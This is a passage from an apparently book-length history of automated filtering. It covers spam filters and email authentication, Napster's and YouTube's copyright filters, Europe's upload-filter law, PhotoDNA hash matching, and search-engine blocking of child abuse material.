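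Graham pushed the economic argument too far as well. He hoped that spammers would give up altogether, but they sent more. In 2009 Microsoft reported that spam made up 97% of all email, a figure that the security writer Graham Cluley repeats in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. Sending spam through other people's infected computers cost so little that spammers could apparently offset a lower response rate by sending more of it.

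Bowers's most serious mistake was to think mainly about the text of messages. A spammer can rewrite a message in minutes, but finding a new server to send it from and a new website to link to takes more effort. Michael Tsai, who developed the filter SpamSieve, replied in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand?* (2002), two days after the essay. He reported that only about two of his last 100,000 spams were so well disguised that he had to read them to be sure, and that his software would have caught both from the headers alone. Bowers did discuss lists of known spamming machines and software that would follow the links, but he expected spammers to get round these too.

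A large provider also has evidence that no single user has, because it can tell when the same message arrives in a million accounts and when thousands of people report it. Even Graham underrated this advantage. He expected the best results from a separate filter for each person and was not optimistic about filters run by providers, since spammers could test their messages against one fixed target. Today most people rely on their provider's filter.

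### Bill Gates and the do-not-email registry

Some optimistic predictions were also wrong. In January 2004, Bill Gates told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved," as CBS News reported in *Gates*. He wanted ways to prove who had sent a message, including puzzles that only a person could solve and calculations that would take a computer little time for a few emails but a lot for millions. He also hoped for tiny payments. Objections on the joke form applied to all of these ideas, since they required a great many people to change how they used email. When the two years were up, CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* quoted an email security executive who told doubters to look in their inboxes.

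A Microsoft spokesman made a more modest forecast in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, saying that spam would be at "a very manageable level" and "almost an afterthought". That came closer to the truth for many people, although later than he expected. The 97% that Microsoft reported in 2009 was a share of the messages sent, and filters kept recipients from seeing most of those.

Congress had meanwhile asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to plan a national do-not-email registry. The FTC's do-not-call list had worked well, with 92% of those who joined saying they got fewer calls. In *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), the FTC advised against creating the email registry until there was a way to verify where a message came from.

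Spammers could hide their identity because of how mail servers exchange messages. The sending server gives its own name, the sender's address and the recipient's address, then transmits the message. Only the recipient's address has to be correct. The reader sees a separate "From" line in the message itself, which need not match anything the server provided, and nobody checked either sender address. Spammers also hid by sending through badly secured servers and through home computers they had taken over with viruses.

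This made it very hard to punish anyone for ignoring a registry. One large internet provider collected 45 million spam messages in 2003 but could link only 2.6 million of them to a person or firm. It had enough evidence to sue or formally warn 91 of these senders, and finding them had taken 12,100 hours, about 133 hours each. A registry of individual addresses would also have given spammers a list of people to email. Britain banned most unsolicited commercial email to individuals in December 2003, and spam rose from 54.9% of British email that month to 60.1% the following April. This is weak evidence by itself, because the share had been rising before the ban, but it did suggest that spammers were ignoring the law.

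The FTC concluded that any registry without authentication was "doomed to fail", and added that with authentication and better filters the country might not need one. The claim was never tested, because Congress never set up a national registry and the registries of children's addresses that Utah and Michigan opened in 2005 were too limited. The FTC had good reasons for its claim, though, and it was more careful than most claims that something can't be done, because it specified what would have to change.

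### Authentication and reputation

Engineers were already developing several authentication systems, and two of them led to standards still in use. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. If a message has a bank's domain in its return address, the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on the bank's list. SPF checks the return address on the envelope, so a spammer can pass by using his own domain there and still put the bank's name in the "From" line.

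With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which grew out of a system that Yahoo was promoting in 2004, the sending domain signs each message with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. The check fails if someone without the secret key made the signature, or if anyone changed the signed parts of the message on the way. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), which a group of companies published in 2012, ties both checks to the address in the "From" line. The domain's owner also uses it to publish whether receivers should deliver mail that fails, put it in the spam folder or refuse it.

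A spammer can register a domain, set up all three correctly and send authenticated spam. But authentication makes it hard for anyone else to send mail under a domain's name, so a provider can keep a record of how each domain behaves, known as the sender's reputation. If many people report a domain's messages or delete them unread, the provider can begin to block them, and the spammer has to start again with a new domain that has no good record. The provider is also less likely to block a long-established company's invoice because it contains some spammy words. Providers kept similar records for the numerical addresses of servers before authentication, but honest and dishonest senders often shared a server.

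The joke form's warning about side effects proved correct. In 2014 Yahoo began telling other providers to refuse any mail with a yahoo.com "From" address that failed these checks. Mailing lists resend their members' messages from their own servers, often with a line added, so messages from Yahoo users failed the checks and were not delivered, and list operators had to rewrite their software.

The form's objection about cooperation held up less well. Authentication did not need everybody to join at once, because a bank that published its list of servers got some protection from every provider that already checked such lists. Since February 2024, two of the largest providers, Google and Yahoo, have required bulk senders to use all three systems, and a company that wants to reach Gmail's users can hardly refuse.

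### Spam filtering in 2025 and 2026

Google says that Gmail, which has more than 2.5 billion users, blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware (Wen 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, the filters stop nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day.

Outsiders cannot check the percentage, because measuring how much spam a filter misses requires reading a sample of the mail it delivered, and only Google has that mail. The figures imply that about 14 million bad messages a day get through, or roughly two per user per year. Many Gmail users would remember more than that. Google may be counting huge numbers of crude messages that it rejects on arrival, or it may not count unwanted marketing as spam. Neither page explains the method or gives the share of good mail that Gmail blocks. A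 catch rate means little without that share, since a filter that blocked everything would catch 100% of spam.

Wen also writes that a new language model blocks 20% more spam than before. A filter that was already stopping 99.9% could not stop 20% more of the same messages, so the two numbers must measure different things. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This figure is more useful because it comes closer to measuring harm, though it also depends on how often people report scams.

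Filters have not driven spammers out of business, as Graham had hoped they would. The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 47% of the world's email in 2024, compared with Brightmail's estimate of 40% in 2003. The two companies had different customers, so the estimates do not show a precise trend.

The messages that do the most damage are rare and carefully written. A criminal may take over a supplier's email account and ask a customer to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. The message comes from the right server, passes every authentication check and may contain no link. Victims reported about $2.8 billion in losses from this kind of fraud to the FBI in 2024. A service could catch 99.9% of all bad emails and still miss much more than 0.1% of the harm.

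Filters also still catch legitimate mail. In 2004 the FTC cited an estimate that internet providers were blocking or filtering 17% of the bulk email that people had agreed to receive. The estimate came from Assurance Systems, which sold help with getting past filters and so had a reason to make the problem look large. Hassan Iqbal and colleagues ran a more independent test, opening email accounts and signing up for messages from candidates in the 2020 American elections. Gmail sent far more of the Republican campaigns' messages to the spam folder than of the Democrats', while Outlook and Yahoo sent more of the Democrats'. This does not show that anyone intended to favor a party, and plenty of people consider all campaign email to be spam. But candidates are harmed when their appeals for money go unread, and Google's 99.9% would not reflect that harm.

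Language models have removed one of the obstacles that protected the early filters. In 2003 Graham wrote that software could not rewrite a spammer's pitch in innocent language: "It would take AI to do that." Any spammer can now have a language model do it for almost nothing, in any language and differently for every recipient. The email security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of the spam its systems detected. The filters had caught these messages, so good prose alone did not get them through. The sample does not show how many others got through, but filters that still depended on telltale words would do much worse.

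Bowers predicted that spammers would soon make automatic filters useless, but he was wrong. The filters still worked after his deadline, and more than twenty years later providers run them on nearly all email, which would be far less usable without them. The joke form's broader claim, that no proposal would end spam, was right only in the sense that none has stopped it completely. Spammers still send it, and filters miss some fraud and lose some legitimate mail, but hardly anyone would choose to switch them off.

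## Copyright filters from Napster to YouTube

Section 230 does not apply to copyright, so a service whose users copied music or films could not rely on the protection that AOL had won in the *Zeran* case. The record companies' first big target was Napster, a free program that appeared in 1999. Its users kept songs on their own computers as MP3s, a compressed format. Napster's servers held only an index of file names, and a user who found a song there copied it straight from another user's machine. Napster argued that people sampled music this way before buying it, or reached songs they already owned, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*

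At first Napster blocked users rather than songs. ABC News' *Napster Shut Down* (2000) reported that Metallica said more than 300,000 users had traded its music, and that Napster shut out over 30,000 of them, but new users kept trading it. In July 2000 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop the copying, but an appeals court found her order too broad. Under new orders in March 2001, the record companies had to name each song and at least one file that contained it. Napster then had to keep searching its index and block every copy. This required more than responding to individual complaints, but much less than checking every file for any possible infringement.

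### Filtering by file name

Napster never received the songs, so it filtered by file name. Napster (2001) described the method in its first compliance report, dated March 12. When a user logged in, the software checked the names of their files before adding them to the index. It rejected any name that contained both an artist and a title from the blocked list, such as "Metallica" and "Enter Sandman". It also rejected any name on a list of file names already linked to blocked songs.

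Users renamed their files to get past Napster's filter. One Beatles song became "Eight (piss-off RIAA) Days a Week" (the RIAA is the Recording Industry Association of America), and others appeared under "John Llennon" and "Hey 2 Jude". A company called Aimster offered a program that turned file names into Pig Latin, but withdrew it after Napster persuaded it to. Napster paid the music data company Gracenote $750,000 for six months' use of a database of misspellings, which included 50 versions of the name 'N Sync alone. It also hired 15 people to enter more variants by hand, and put about 30% of its workforce on the task.

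By Napster's third report, dated April 3, the list had grown to about 311,504 artist-title pairs and 1,717,602 file names. Napster had also added a filter that returned no results when anyone searched for a blocked song. It was beginning to block by keyword, so it would block any file with both "Jimi" and "Purple" in its name, whether or not the song was "Purple Haze". The average user had offered 220 songs before the filtering began, and that number fell by more than half. The record companies had found over 70% of their works by typing in the correct names. Napster said that the same searches now found none, though this doesn't show how much music people were still trading under wrong names.

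The filter also blocked music that people were allowed to share. Metallica objected to the trading of its studio recordings but not its live ones, and the software could not tell them apart by name. It also blocked Pat Boone's version of "Enter Sandman". Stricter rules would have blocked even more permitted music. One publisher claimed a single arrangement of "Ave Maria", and blocking the title would have removed more than 200 others.

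Many mistakes came from the record companies' lists, which they had compiled with automated searches. Napster's expert estimated that about 10% of roughly 8 million file names were listed under the wrong song. One entry listed "Sex on the Beach" by the Vengaboys as "Fun, Fun, Fun" by the Beach Boys, apparently because the file was in a folder called "fun stuff". Napster had an interest in publicising such errors, but it gave the court examples.

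### From "not feasible" to 99.4% in fourteen weeks

The record companies wanted Napster to examine the music instead of the file names, and Napster replied that the available methods were not feasible. One method was to compare checksums, short codes calculated from the exact contents of a file. Napster was right that a list of checksums would never be complete, because copying the same CD twice can produce two different ones. Metallica had sent Napster 470,846 checksums for about 96 songs, or nearly 5,000 per song.

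Napster also objected to audio fingerprinting, which recognises the sound of a recording even when the file has changed. It called this "more a theoretical solution than a commercially practicable one". Developers had produced the technology only in the previous several months, their databases covered a small fraction of commonly played songs, and Napster thought searches would probably be too slow. Napster needed to check 100,000 or more files per second. A different Gracenote technology, which read identifying tags in files, could check about 1,000.

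At a hearing that spring, according to Out-Law, Patel called Napster's filtering "disgraceful" and told the company, "You created this monster, you figure it out." She appointed a technical expert, A.J. Nichols, to advise her on what Napster could do. On June 27, Napster moved its entire service to a filter based on fingerprinting, twelve weeks after the report that had dismissed the technique. The new filter missed some songs, so Napster suspended file transfers on July 1 to correct the database. On July 11, Napster announced that it had told Patel the system was over 99% effective.

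Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* gives the rate as 99.4% and reports that music industry monitors had found 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files, which Napster's lawyer Steven Cohen described as an error rate of 0.02%. Cohen's figure is the share of all files on the system that should not have been there, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The 99.4% is closer to the share of copyrighted songs that the filter caught. If that rate applied to all the pairs on the April list, about 1,900 songs were still getting through.

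Judge Patel said that Napster could not resume transfers until the number of unauthorised songs getting through was zero. Cohen answered that the engineers would never reach zero, "because that would assume human perfection". The record companies' lawyer, Russell Frackman, argued that even one unauthorised song could reach millions of people. Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, upheld Patel's order for the appeals court. He noted that the zero requirement applied only to songs the companies had properly listed, for which Napster had to do "everything feasible", though its engineers could do that and still miss a song.

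Cohen was right that no filter would stop all infringement, but he lost because Judge Patel required one that did. Eight months earlier, Judge Gomez had not required perfection from Yahoo, and Napster's new system would have met his standard. Patel had some reason to be stricter, since Napster had built its business on copying and had for months used a filter that any user could defeat by misspelling a name. Napster never resumed free transfers and went bankrupt in 2002. Many of its users moved to services such as Kazaa, which had no central index that a court could order anyone to filter.

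### YouTube and Viacom

YouTube, which opened in 2005 and became part of Google the next year, stored its users' videos on its own servers, so it could examine them. It also had a legal defence under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects a service that hosts users' files if it removes infringing ones when the copyright owner complains and meets other conditions. The Act does not require the service to search for infringing files.

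YouTube did not say that screening was impossible. In September 2006 it promised Warner Music a system for identifying the label's songs by the end of the year. Early in 2007 it began using audio fingerprints from Audible Magic, but only for companies that had signed licensing deals. Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, complained that YouTube would protect only companies that did business with it. In March 2007 Viacom sued for $1 billion.

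YouTube argued that copyright owners were responsible for finding infringing clips, and that it removed them promptly. When Viacom listed about 100,000 videos in February 2007, YouTube took down nearly all of them by the next business day. YouTube also said it could not tell from a clip whether the owner had approved it. Its chief counsel, Zahavah Levine, wrote in 2010 that Viacom had secretly uploaded its own material through at least 18 marketing agencies, then demanded the removal of clips that turned out to be among those uploads.

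In July 2007 Google's lawyer told the court hearing Viacom's lawsuit that a video fingerprinting tool would be ready that autumn. YouTube launched the tool, later known as Content ID, in October, and warned at the time that no technology could tell legal clips from infringing ones without the copyright owners' help. Viacom did not pursue claims about the period after May 2008, by which time YouTube was using the system on Viacom's programmes. YouTube won in the trial court in 2010 and, after an appeals court sent part of the case back, again in 2013. The companies settled in 2014.

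### How Content ID finds a match

A record label or film studio gives YouTube a copy of the work, called a reference file, with details of who owns it and where. YouTube's software makes a fingerprint of the reference file and compares new and existing videos with it. YouTube has not published the exact method, but in 2003 the engineer Avery Wang described one way of recognising audio, developed for the music service Shazam.

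Wang's software works out which frequencies are present at each moment of a song and keeps only the strongest points, because these usually survive compression and background noise. It pairs nearby points and turns each pair's two frequencies and the time between them into a number, which it stores with its position in the song. To identify a new recording, the software calculates numbers the same way and looks them up.

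A few numbers will match by chance, so the software also checks their timing. If a song starts 12 seconds into a holiday video, the genuine matches will all come 12 seconds later in the video than in the song, while accidental matches will be scattered. Video fingerprinting applies a similar idea to visual features and their order. Related techniques recognise known illegal images, and some AI companies check their models' output for copyrighted text.

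Uploaders try to disguise copied material, and YouTube lists mirrored pictures, added frames, altered colours and shifted pitch among their methods. Changing the pitch moves every frequency, so a large enough change would defeat Wang's original technique. Engineers can make the matching more tolerant, but too much tolerance leads to claims against works that are merely similar.

When Content ID finds a match, it makes a claim on the video and follows the instructions the copyright owner has already given. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* lists three choices: block the video, track how many people watch it, or run advertisements and collect the money, sometimes sharing it with the uploader. An owner can block a video in one country and earn from it in another.

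Copyright owners choose to earn money from more than 90% of Content ID claims. *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, by Grosse Ruse-Khan, describes a broader shift from blocking to monetization. This shift makes errors less disruptive for viewers, because a mistaken claim usually leaves the video online, but the uploader can lose the income. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid owners $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID. Napster offered the record companies nothing comparable while its filter was running.

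### 2.5 billion claims in 2025

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, nearly 7 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. It accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Almost all of its claims are automatic: TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reported that copyright owners made only 0.31% of that year's claims by hand.

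Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and 67.42% of the disputes ended in their favour. That comes to about 8.7 million successful disputes, or nearly 24,000 a day. They make up 0.35% of all claims, but this is not necessarily Content ID's error rate.

The conclusion would be a mistake, partly because disputes are reviewed by the company that made the claim, with no independent person deciding who was right. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) explains that the uploader wins if the company releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days. Some successful disputes may therefore involve valid claims that the company did not bother to defend, and some unsuccessful ones may involve companies that refused to admit an error.

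A bigger problem is that many people with a good case may never dispute a claim. Some don't understand the process, or their video earns too little to be worth the effort. Others are afraid because, if they lose a dispute and appeal, the claimant can answer with a formal removal request, which may lead to a penalty against the whole channel. According to YouTube, 1,405,147 disputes failed in the second half of 2023, and uploaders appealed only 84,665 of them, or 6%. Katharine Trendacosta of EFF, quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube's Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, argues that video makers give up income and edit lawful work to avoid risking their accounts.

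If every successful dispute exposed a false claim, but only one in ten people who received a false claim disputed it and won, there would have been about 87 million false claims in 2025, or 3.5% of the total, with the same dispute rate. The dispute rate also leaves out everything that Content ID missed, because people can only dispute claims that were made.

Some of those misses drew large audiences. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reported in 2025 that the researcher Krzysztof Franaszek had found pirated films and television programmes on YouTube with more than 250 million views in total. Over 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*. YouTube replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, but that figure doesn't show what share of pirated videos it caught.

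Outsiders can estimate the error rates by uploading test videos. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand privately. Content ID claimed 45% of those it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. These rates are for the test videos, not YouTube's ordinary mix of uploads, but they are far worse than the dispute figures suggest. The researchers consider the matching technology advanced. They attribute the false claims to "copyright trolls" and most of the imbalance to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID. Major labels used the system more effectively than independent ones did.

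### Recognising a work and judging a use

A fingerprint can show that a video contains 20 seconds of a particular recording, but not who owns the recording, whether the uploader has a licence, or whether the law allows the use without one. American law permits some copying as fair use, for purposes such as criticism, and a critic's video can contain the same 20 seconds as a pirate's. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Automated anti-piracy systems* (2019) points out that even legal specialists find it difficult to decide whether such an exception applies.

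Ownership errors can spread quickly. In one case that YouTube describes, a news channel supplied a reference file that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then claimed videos on other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own. The matches were correct, but the news channel did not own the footage. YouTube says that one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, and gives this as a reason for limiting access to Content ID. In 2025 it gave 7,626 rights holders access, while 295,531 used the ordinary web form for removal requests. YouTube judged that more than 6% of the requests on that form were probably false claims of ownership.

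People can also automate abuse of the other tools. In October 2026 the company Media Nov Records used its own takedown software against the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube removed her video, penalised her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. Nothing published about the case shows that Content ID was involved, and better audio matching would not have prevented the error, because the recording was hers.

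YouTube says it is "not a court of law" and cannot decide ownership disputes. It leaves them to the two sides and, as a last resort, the courts. In 2025 only 10,698 claims reached the stage at which the owner had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

### Europe's argument over upload filters

European judges had to decide whether a government could require this kind of screening. In 2007 a Belgian court ordered the internet provider Scarlet to make it impossible for its customers to exchange music belonging to members of SABAM, which collects royalties for composers and publishers. A court expert had found many technical obstacles but did not entirely rule out filtering. Scarlet appealed, saying it could not comply because such filters were unproven and its network might lack the capacity.

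The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for Scarlet in 2011 without deciding whether the filter was possible. The filter would have required Scarlet to monitor all its customers' traffic, indefinitely and at its own expense. The judges held that this breached the European ban on general monitoring duties and interfered too much with Scarlet's freedom to run its business. They added that a filter might mistake lawful files for unlawful ones and so restrict free expression. In 2012 the court ruled the same way for Netlog, a social network that stored its users' files much as YouTube did.

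Brieske and Peukert explain in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* that, under the older European rules, platforms were generally not directly liable for what users uploaded unless they actively contributed to the infringement. Record companies wanted to change this because it limited what they could demand from YouTube for licences. In 2016 the European Commission proposed a copyright directive whose Article 13 (later Article 17) mentioned "effective content recognition technologies".

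YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, campaigned against the draft in 2018. She pointed to Content ID as proof that software could recognise songs, but objected that YouTube did not always know who owned them. The hit song "Despacito" had many rights holders, she wrote, and YouTube had agreements with several of them but could not identify some of the others. She warned that if YouTube were liable for any unlicensed share of a song's rights, it might have to block the "Despacito" video, along with millions of others. She said no company could accept the financial risk.

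The version that became law in 2019 was milder than the one she attacked. A platform without a licence can avoid liability if it makes its "best efforts" to obtain one, to block works their owners have identified, and to remove other works after a complaint and keep them from returning. Young, small services have lighter duties. The article also protects quotation, criticism and parody, forbids general monitoring, and requires that a person review users' complaints.

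Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duties, but the court upheld them in *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022). It accepted that large platforms would need automatic filters, since nobody in the case had suggested a workable alternative. But it said a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with free expression. Platforms did not have to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know that it was unlawful.

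Most member states put the directive into national law after the June 2021 deadline, and Poland did so only in 2024. Germany tried to write the distinction between copying and lawful use into rules that software could follow. Under German law, a clip of up to 15 seconds of music or film can generally stay online while the parties dispute it, if the uploader has combined it with other material, used less than half of the original and made little or no money from it. Software can measure a clip's length, though the rule will sometimes protect an infringing clip.

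YouTube did not leave Europe or block videos on the scale that Wojcicki had feared, but legislators changed the 2018 draft she was criticizing, so this does not prove her wrong about it. It is also unclear how much lawful material the final law has kept offline. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, considered YouTube's first dispute figures evidence of overblocking, but those figures were global and had no earlier period for comparison. YouTube has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools, and EFF argues that compulsory filters would secure its dominance because no rival could afford a similar system. Smaller services can buy fingerprinting from suppliers such as Audible Magic, but they still have to handle the disputes.

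Napster's claim that audio fingerprinting was not feasible was proved wrong within three months, and Cohen's claim about reaching zero held only for perfect screening. Scarlet's claim is undecided, because the court stopped the order before anyone built the filter. The claim that software cannot decide ownership or fair use has held so far. YouTube has run Content ID for almost two decades without solving that problem. Instead, it lets owners make the first decision and leaves uploaders to object.

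## Search engines and illegal material

Search engines host almost none of the pages they list, so removing a link from the results leaves the page online for anyone who has the address. Search companies have given this as a reason why screening is not their job, but they have had a good screening tool for one kind of material since 2009.

### How PhotoDNA recognises a photograph

Hash matching recognises copies of a known image or video by comparing short digital fingerprints, or hashes. Exact fingerprints were of little use against people who traded images of child sexual abuse, because any small edit to an image changes its fingerprint. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA to solve this problem. Microsoft gives the software away, and more than 150 organisations use it.

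Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full method, but Steinebach (2024) pieced together the likely steps in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. The software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, and covers it with 36 overlapping squares, each six pixels wide. In each square it measures how much the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers between 0 and 255. The resulting 144 numbers are the fingerprint.

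To measure the distance between two pictures, the software takes the difference between each pair of numbers, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The distance is 60 if all 144 numbers differ by 5, and 240 if they all differ by 20. Steinebach suggests a threshold between 150 and 175, so a distance of 60 would count as a match and 240 would not.

A resized copy matches because PhotoDNA shrinks every picture to the same tiny size. Steinebach tested 2,000 photographs with a threshold of 150, and the software recognised nearly 99% of the copies that he had resized or heavily compressed. Cropping reduced recognition far more, because it moves everything in the picture relative to the squares. When he cut nine rows and nine columns of pixels from pictures 400 pixels long, the software recognised only 16% of them, and it recognised none when he cut nineteen of each. It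 also failed to recognise mirrored and rotated pictures, though Microsoft announced an update for those in 2023.

PhotoDNA detects only known images. Someone must first find a picture, judge it illegal and add its fingerprint to a list, so a new photograph of abuse will match nothing.

Published estimates of how often PhotoDNA flags an innocent picture differ widely. The child protection charity ICMEC gives a rate of 1 in 10 billion in its description of the software, *PhotoDNA*, and the European Commission gives 1 in 50 billion. Steinebach mentions a claim of less than 1 in a trillion, which he doubts. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the Commission's figure to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how he reached it. The same figure appears in a list of requirements that Farid, Microsoft and an American child protection centre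 drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, so it may have begun as a target.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran PhotoDNA on about 198,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and found one false match at a threshold of 150. They consider this far worse than the official rate of 1 in 50 billion, but that depends on whether the rate is per photograph or per comparison. The photographs make up about 19.6 billion pairs, so one false match is roughly 1 in 20 billion comparisons, which is fairly close to the official rate.

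A service, however, compares each upload with its whole list. If the list contains 1 million images, a rate of 1 false match in 20 billion comparisons would flag 1 in 20,000 innocent uploads, or 50,000 a day at a service that receives a billion pictures daily. If the rate were 1 in 50 billion per upload, the same service would flag one innocent picture every 50 days. A single match is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and celebrity portraits look more alike than most photographs. Still, the two estimates differ so much that a person ought to check a match before anyone calls the police. The same researchers found that PhotoDNA missed more than 20% of the pairs that looked the same to a person, a much worse result than Steinebach's.

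### What Cameron said the companies had said

On July 22, 2013, the British prime minister, David Cameron, complained in a speech, *The internet and pornography*, that search engines removed illegal images only after somebody had reported them, usually to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that lists pages containing them (Cameron, 2013). He wanted the companies to look for the images themselves and to return no results for a blacklist of search terms that the police would supply. He threatened a new law if they had made too little progress by October.

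In November, Google and Microsoft announced that they had cleaned up their results. According to Cameron, quoted in the UK government's *PM hosts internet safety summit*, the two companies had told him in July that blocking search results "couldn't be done, that it shouldn't be done".

The companies' own public statements were less dramatic. Google (2009) was already saying that it used lists from designated organisations to remove abuse sites from its results. Shortly before Cameron's speech, Google spokesman Scott Rubin gave the same account of its work with the IWF, according to DW's *UK porn ban*. On the day of the speech, Google said that it had a "zero tolerance attitude" to abuse images and used its own systems to find them. Google did not claim in any of these statements that blocking searches was impossible.

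Cameron's July speech does not report such a claim either. He said the companies compared themselves to a pipe, no more responsible for what passed through it than the Post Office was for the contents of a parcel. He added that some of them had defended these searches on grounds of free speech. Both are arguments about what a search engine should do. He mentioned technical obstacles only as a possibility, and told the companies to use their "great brains" to overcome them. The companies may have said more in private. Abbany (2013), in *No light on the darknet*, wrote that they had "refused for months", but they could have refused to do something they knew how to do.

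Outsiders did doubt that it would work. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search engines since the 1990s, predicted in Search Engine Land's *UK Prime Minister Attacks Google, Bing & Yahoo On Child Porn* that the companies would block innocent pictures. He also pointed out that people looking for abuse images used code words. If they switched to ordinary words, a blacklist updated to match would block ordinary searches. The campaign group Index on Censorship made a similar objection.

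### What the companies built

In *Protecting children from sexual abuse*, published on November 18, 2013, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, wrote that the company had put more than 200 people to work on the problem over the previous three months. They had cleaned up the results for over 100,000 queries and added warnings to more than 13,000. Microsoft (2013) made similar changes to Bing, which also supplied Yahoo's results. The National Crime Agency tested a blacklist of search terms and found that the terms no longer led to abuse images.

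Cameron had asked Google to return an empty page for suspicious searches. Google instead removed the illegal links from the results. Mistakes therefore did less harm, because a worried parent or a researcher who typed a suspicious phrase would still find lawful pages.

Schmidt did claim that one task could not be automated. He wrote that computers could not "reliably distinguish between innocent pictures of kids at bathtime and genuine abuse", so a person always had to review a new image before Google could fingerprint it. The claim applied only to new images, and Google still acted on known images and on the words in a search.

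Techdirt's *Google Announces More Child Porn Blocking Efforts* objected that much of this was old news, because Google had been removing illegal images from its results for years. That was true, and Cameron had said so in July. The main change was that Google now filtered searches as well as removing reported pages, so it could keep out pages that nobody had reported yet. Both companies could have done this earlier. The Conversation's *Blocks just move child porn under the counter* pointed out that they had already filtered searches to satisfy the Chinese government.

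A more serious objection was that the filters were in the wrong place. Jim Gamble, who had run Britain's police centre for child protection online, said of offenders, "They don't go on to Google to search for images" (Hui, 2013, *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results*). He said they used peer-to-peer networks, where people copy files directly from one another's computers. John Carr, who advised the government on child safety, agreed that those networks mattered but saw no reason to start with the hardest part of the problem.

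### Whether people stopped searching

Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, compiled 72 English terms that people used to look for abuse images and tracked their popularity on Google from January 2011 to August 2014. Searches for these terms fell by 67% after July 2013, while searches for adult pornography stayed level. Searches for the same terms did not fall on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar blocks. This suggests that interest had not simply faded. Searches on Yandex didn't rise either, so Google's users had apparently not moved there.

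The timing makes it hard to say what caused the fall. The fall began in July, when Cameron gave his speech, but the companies did not announce their changes until November. Some people may have stopped because the publicity frightened them, or because newspapers had begun reporting in June on how much internet traffic American and British intelligence agencies collected. A change of slang is a less likely explanation, since it should have reduced the same searches on Yandex. Steel's figures show that fewer people used Google to look for these images, but he could not rule out a move to peer-to-peer networks or to Tor, which hides its users' locations, so the number of people who saw the images may not have fallen.

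Gamble may have been right about experienced offenders, but Steel considered search engines the likely gateway for people looking for the first time. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which most offenders said they had first come across such material by accident on the open web. Offenders have an obvious reason to say it was an accident, but search is a sensible place to intervene whether or not they were looking for the material.

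People still search for illegal material. From August 2024 to January 2025, Google showed its warning on about 20 million queries a month, including some from people who were only looking for news stories. Google now relies mainly on classifiers that predict what the user is looking for, supplemented by word lists, so it depends less on knowing the latest slang. In February 2025 it changed the warning in eleven regions to emphasise the consequences of searching and where to get help. Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, found that the new wording reduced further searches of this kind in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old one. Users clicked on a link to a source of help after only 0.73% of the warnings.

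### Max Mosley's photographs

While Google was preparing its announcement, it was also fighting Max Mosley's demand that it filter a handful of pictures. In March 2008 the British newspaper *News of the World* had published secretly filmed images of Mosley, then head of the body that governs Formula One racing, at a sex party. The High Court ruled that the paper had invaded his privacy, rejected its claim that the party had a Nazi theme, and awarded him £60,000. By then the pictures were all over the web. Google removed hundreds of pages from its results when Mosley reported them, but new copies kept appearing, so he sued to make it filter the pictures themselves.

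This was easy compared with most of the screening in earlier sections. The pictures were known and few, and Google had offered a tool for finding copies of a picture since 2011. Such services use hash matching, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom. A parliamentary committee reported in March 2012 that Google accepted it could develop such a filter but objected in principle. The committee found the objection unconvincing.

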